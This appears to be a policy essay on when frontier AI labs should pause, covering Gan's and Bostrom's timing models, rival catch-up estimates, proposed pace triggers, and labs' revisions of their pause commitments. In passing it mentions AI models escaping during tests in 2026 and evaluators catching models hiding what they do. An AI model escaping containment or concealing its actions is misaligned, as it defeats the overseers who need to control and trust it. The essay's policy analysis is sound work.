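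If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the best time for a 12-month pause is the start of the takeoff. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 15%, provided the lab moves the freed compute to safety and afterwards follows its original schedule a year late. If stronger models instead make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing at once would still reduce the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the best start. In this model, pausing several months too early gives up little of the benefit, but pausing too late makes things worse.

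These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the rate that makes a 12-month pause at the start cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. The AI Futures Project had guessed that 40% for a different policy, in which assessors cap each company's risk. A companion paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), acknowledges that using the figure this way is a modelling choice that makes safety research productive. It also puts Anthropic's safety work at about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Under Gan's assumptions, doubling a lab's safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

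Under the formula, a pause at the start lowers the risk only if m exceeds w/A, or about 0.0017, which is 2% of the rate Gan assumes. That threshold rises to half the assumed rate by month 14.8 and to the full rate by month 15.9. So an early pause would lower the risk unless safety research were nearly useless, but the reduction might be far too small to justify giving up a lead.

### Moving fast to AGI and pausing before deployment

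The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks the best time for a pause is after developers reach AGI capability. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would reach that capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

His starting point is that people are already dying. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a superintelligence under control could extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, launching at once gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

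(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Waiting makes sense if safety work lowers the risk faster than people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p and safety work reduces it at a continuous annual rate r, the best delay in years is

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

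| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| **1%** | None |
| **10%** | 9.4 years |
| **50%** | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

Bostrom then divides the wait into stages. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it in confinement and use it to help with the research, an advantage he calls a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause is often a few months to a few years, and it is sometimes worth hurrying to reach the windfall.

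All of this assumes a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people alive today count. On this view, extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone now living, and the loss of future generations adds nothing. Bostrom presents it as one perspective among several and says it doesn't by itself support any policy. He notes that his 2003 work showed that if future people also count, as they do in an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

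The 97% figure depends mostly on assuming that AI offers 1,400 years of life, that nothing else can, and that later generations don't count. Anyone who accepts this will tolerate an enormous risk. But people alive today also care about what happens to their children and to humanity, and many would refuse the gamble for that reason. The calculation also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but a patient consents to surgery, whereas a lab would impose the risk on everyone without their consent. He acknowledges that better medicine without AGI would also weaken the case for hurrying.

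The advice on timing can hold despite these objections, because researchers could learn more in a month with the finished system than in a month without it, whatever one thinks about future generations. It is harder to reconcile with Gan's result. If "harbor" means the end of the takeoff, a lab that waits until then to pause has already passed through the most dangerous months, and Gan finds that pausing that late raises the risk. They differ because in Bostrom's main model the catastrophe happens at launch, so a finished system kept in a lab does little harm, while Gan's includes danger from every AI model in use. The accidents of 2026, in which AI models escaped during tests, support Gan on this point. A lab that wanted to follow Bostrom would therefore have to limit internal use as strictly as public release.

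### How long a leader can wait

Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer alone is relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. He also observes that the top developers are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

A lab gives up less by waiting when its compute is growing. Suppose its original research path would take half its compute. If its compute quadruples every year and it starts a year late, the same path takes only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety research and customers. Gan's plan uses this by having the lab put all its compute into safety research first, then follow its original schedule late. Of the versions that keep the danger below a fixed monthly limit, the one that takes the least from customers has 7.5 months of pure safety research. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose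 4.1% of the value of five years' service.

That plan suits a regulator better than a company. Customers get nothing for 7.5 months and lose about half the value of the first two years. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would give up about $42 billion of revenue in those months. It has enough cash to survive that, but many of its customers would probably move to rivals. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the lab does, but a lab without revenue would struggle to keep buying it.

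Rivals limit the wait too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country whose rival is six months behind. The leader can stop for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it, twice as long as its lead, because much of the rival's progress comes from copying and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. If the rival's own research runs at a steady speed and u is the ratio of its progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops, then

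months until overtaken / months of lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If copying supplies 80% of the rival's progress, the leader can pause for twice the length of its lead. If copying supplies half, the leader can pause for about 1.4 times the length of its lead.

The 12-month figure is less solid than it sounds, because the AI Futures Project estimated it and Gan then fitted the model to match. It also applies to a rival with much weaker research of its own. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even from six months behind. An American lab watching another American lab should use a figure closer to 4.4 months, and reduce it further because its lead is usually shorter than six months.

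A leader that slows down keeps its position better than one that stops. Against the weaker rival in Gan's scenario, a leader that devoted a little under 1% of compute to capability research would stay ahead indefinitely. If it devoted only 0.5%, the rival could overtake it after about 20 months.

Gan estimates that a 12-month pause by the leading country alone would cut the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and that a joint pause of the same length would cut it to 27%. But both figures assume that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger everywhere. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the chance at 79%.

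### What should change a lab's pace

A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, at which a lab changes its pace. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Signal | Slow down if | Speed up if |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety findings** | A model attacks an outside system, or evaluators catch it hiding what it does | Two successive models pass secret tests written by evaluators |
| **Recursive self-improvement** | A year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months | Progress returns to the old rate for a year |
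| **A rival's position** | The nearest rival is more than six months behind | A less careful rival moves three months ahead, and the lab's own safety findings are good |
| **Revenue against plan** | Revenue is below the forecast behind the last compute order for two quarters | Revenue is above that forecast for two quarters |
| **The law** | A limit binds every close rival | The limit lapses and rivals accelerate |

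Outside evaluators should establish whether a safety trigger has occurred, and the board should decide when work resumes. Managers responsible for the training run should make neither decision. A lab can explain away an accident by saying the test was badly designed, which will sometimes be true. Amodei warns of two other excuses for ignoring the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was hurt and that it was one company's failure.

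A lab can also put too much trust in good test results. Bostrom models a developer that considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Its system fails each test with a probability equal to the system's true risk. The average risk is 50% before any test, about 20% after one pass, and about 9% after three passes in a row, ignoring any improvement between tests. Such tests can expose a terrible system, but passing them doesn't certify that a system is safe. They are still useful, because a developer that lets the results decide its launch date does better than one that fixes the date in advance.

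Recursive self-improvement is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for it, which Anthropic crosses if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if capabilities advance as much in one year as they normally would have in two. In the second case, AI must also be a plausible main cause, and the trend must point to still faster acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would be close to the two-years-in-one threshold, although METR looked only at well-defined tasks.

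A lab could dismiss the signal by attributing the speed to new chips or extra staff. Under Anthropic's July revision, the threshold also isn't crossed if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway, but a lab could use AI for almost all of its research and still remain below the threshold. Crossing it can require an outside review, but doesn't require a pause.

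At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway. This extra check is sensible because that argument is the first excuse a lab in a race will use.

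Labs can't see each other's unreleased models, so evaluators who work inside several of them would have to confirm who is ahead. Without these evaluators, a lab can always justify not slowing down by saying that a rival may be close behind, or speeding up by saying that one may be ahead.

The revenue trigger should change compute orders and nothing else. The finance chief can report the figures, but directors who did not approve the original order should decide whether to stop buying. Managers will probably blame a revenue shortfall on one weak model or a temporary shortage of chips. They may well be right, but managers at a lab in real trouble would give the same reasons. The lab should never shorten safety tests because of a shortfall, although the temptation to do so will be greatest then.

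A change in the law may be the simplest signal, because a law has a text and a date. The company's lawyers can tell the board whether the law also binds rivals, which determines how much the lab loses by slowing further. But here too, a lab can use definitions to avoid slowing down, for instance by deciding that its new model isn't advanced enough for the rule to apply.

### Whether labs keep their promises to pause

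The two best-known sets of triggers are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both companies have rewritten these policies to take more account of rivals that don't pause.

| Date | Document | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
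| **December 2023** | OpenAI's first framework | OpenAI stops developing a model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards |
| **October 2024** | Anthropic's version 2.0 | Anthropic might lower its standards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI's second version | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
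| **February 2026** | Anthropic's version 3.0 | Anthropic promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are also safe |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The promise had an emergency exception for something like a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover carelessness by an ordinary competitor. In 2025 OpenAI set conditions on its own exception. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

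Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay a model that crosses the self-improvement threshold if clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for the case where every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, without committing to do so.

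This policy is close to Bostrom's idea of a leader using its lead to slow down, and is reasonable for a lab that fears becoming marginal. But because leads last a few weeks and rivals keep their best models hidden, Anthropic may never have the clear evidence that the promise requires.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made its commitment. The difference by 2026 was that the models were much closer to the point where keeping the commitment would slow development.

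*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. The exceptions in earlier versions of the policy support this, but the post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless and asks why others should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

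*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, including 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand.

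Labs do sometimes slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, though no rule forced them to and Anthropic had already dropped its promise. An accident or a chief executive's change of mind did more to slow them down than the written triggers had. But a rival can't rely on another company changing its mind, whereas a promise it could rely on might persuade it to slow down too.

Labs are more likely to keep promises that put them at little disadvantage. In Gan's racing model, a six-week delay only slightly lowers a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, so a lab could promise a delay that long whatever its rivals do. It could say from the start that longer pauses depend on what its rivals do. If it later weakens a trigger, it could apply the change only to models it has not begun to train, so that nobody can move the threshold just as a model reaches it.

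California law requires large developers to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change. Zhu argues that they should also have to list every commitment they alter, since a general explanation can leave out the important ones. Anthropic has gone further since May 2025 by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision, so outsiders can see how it reworded its self-improvement threshold in April 2026 and again in July.
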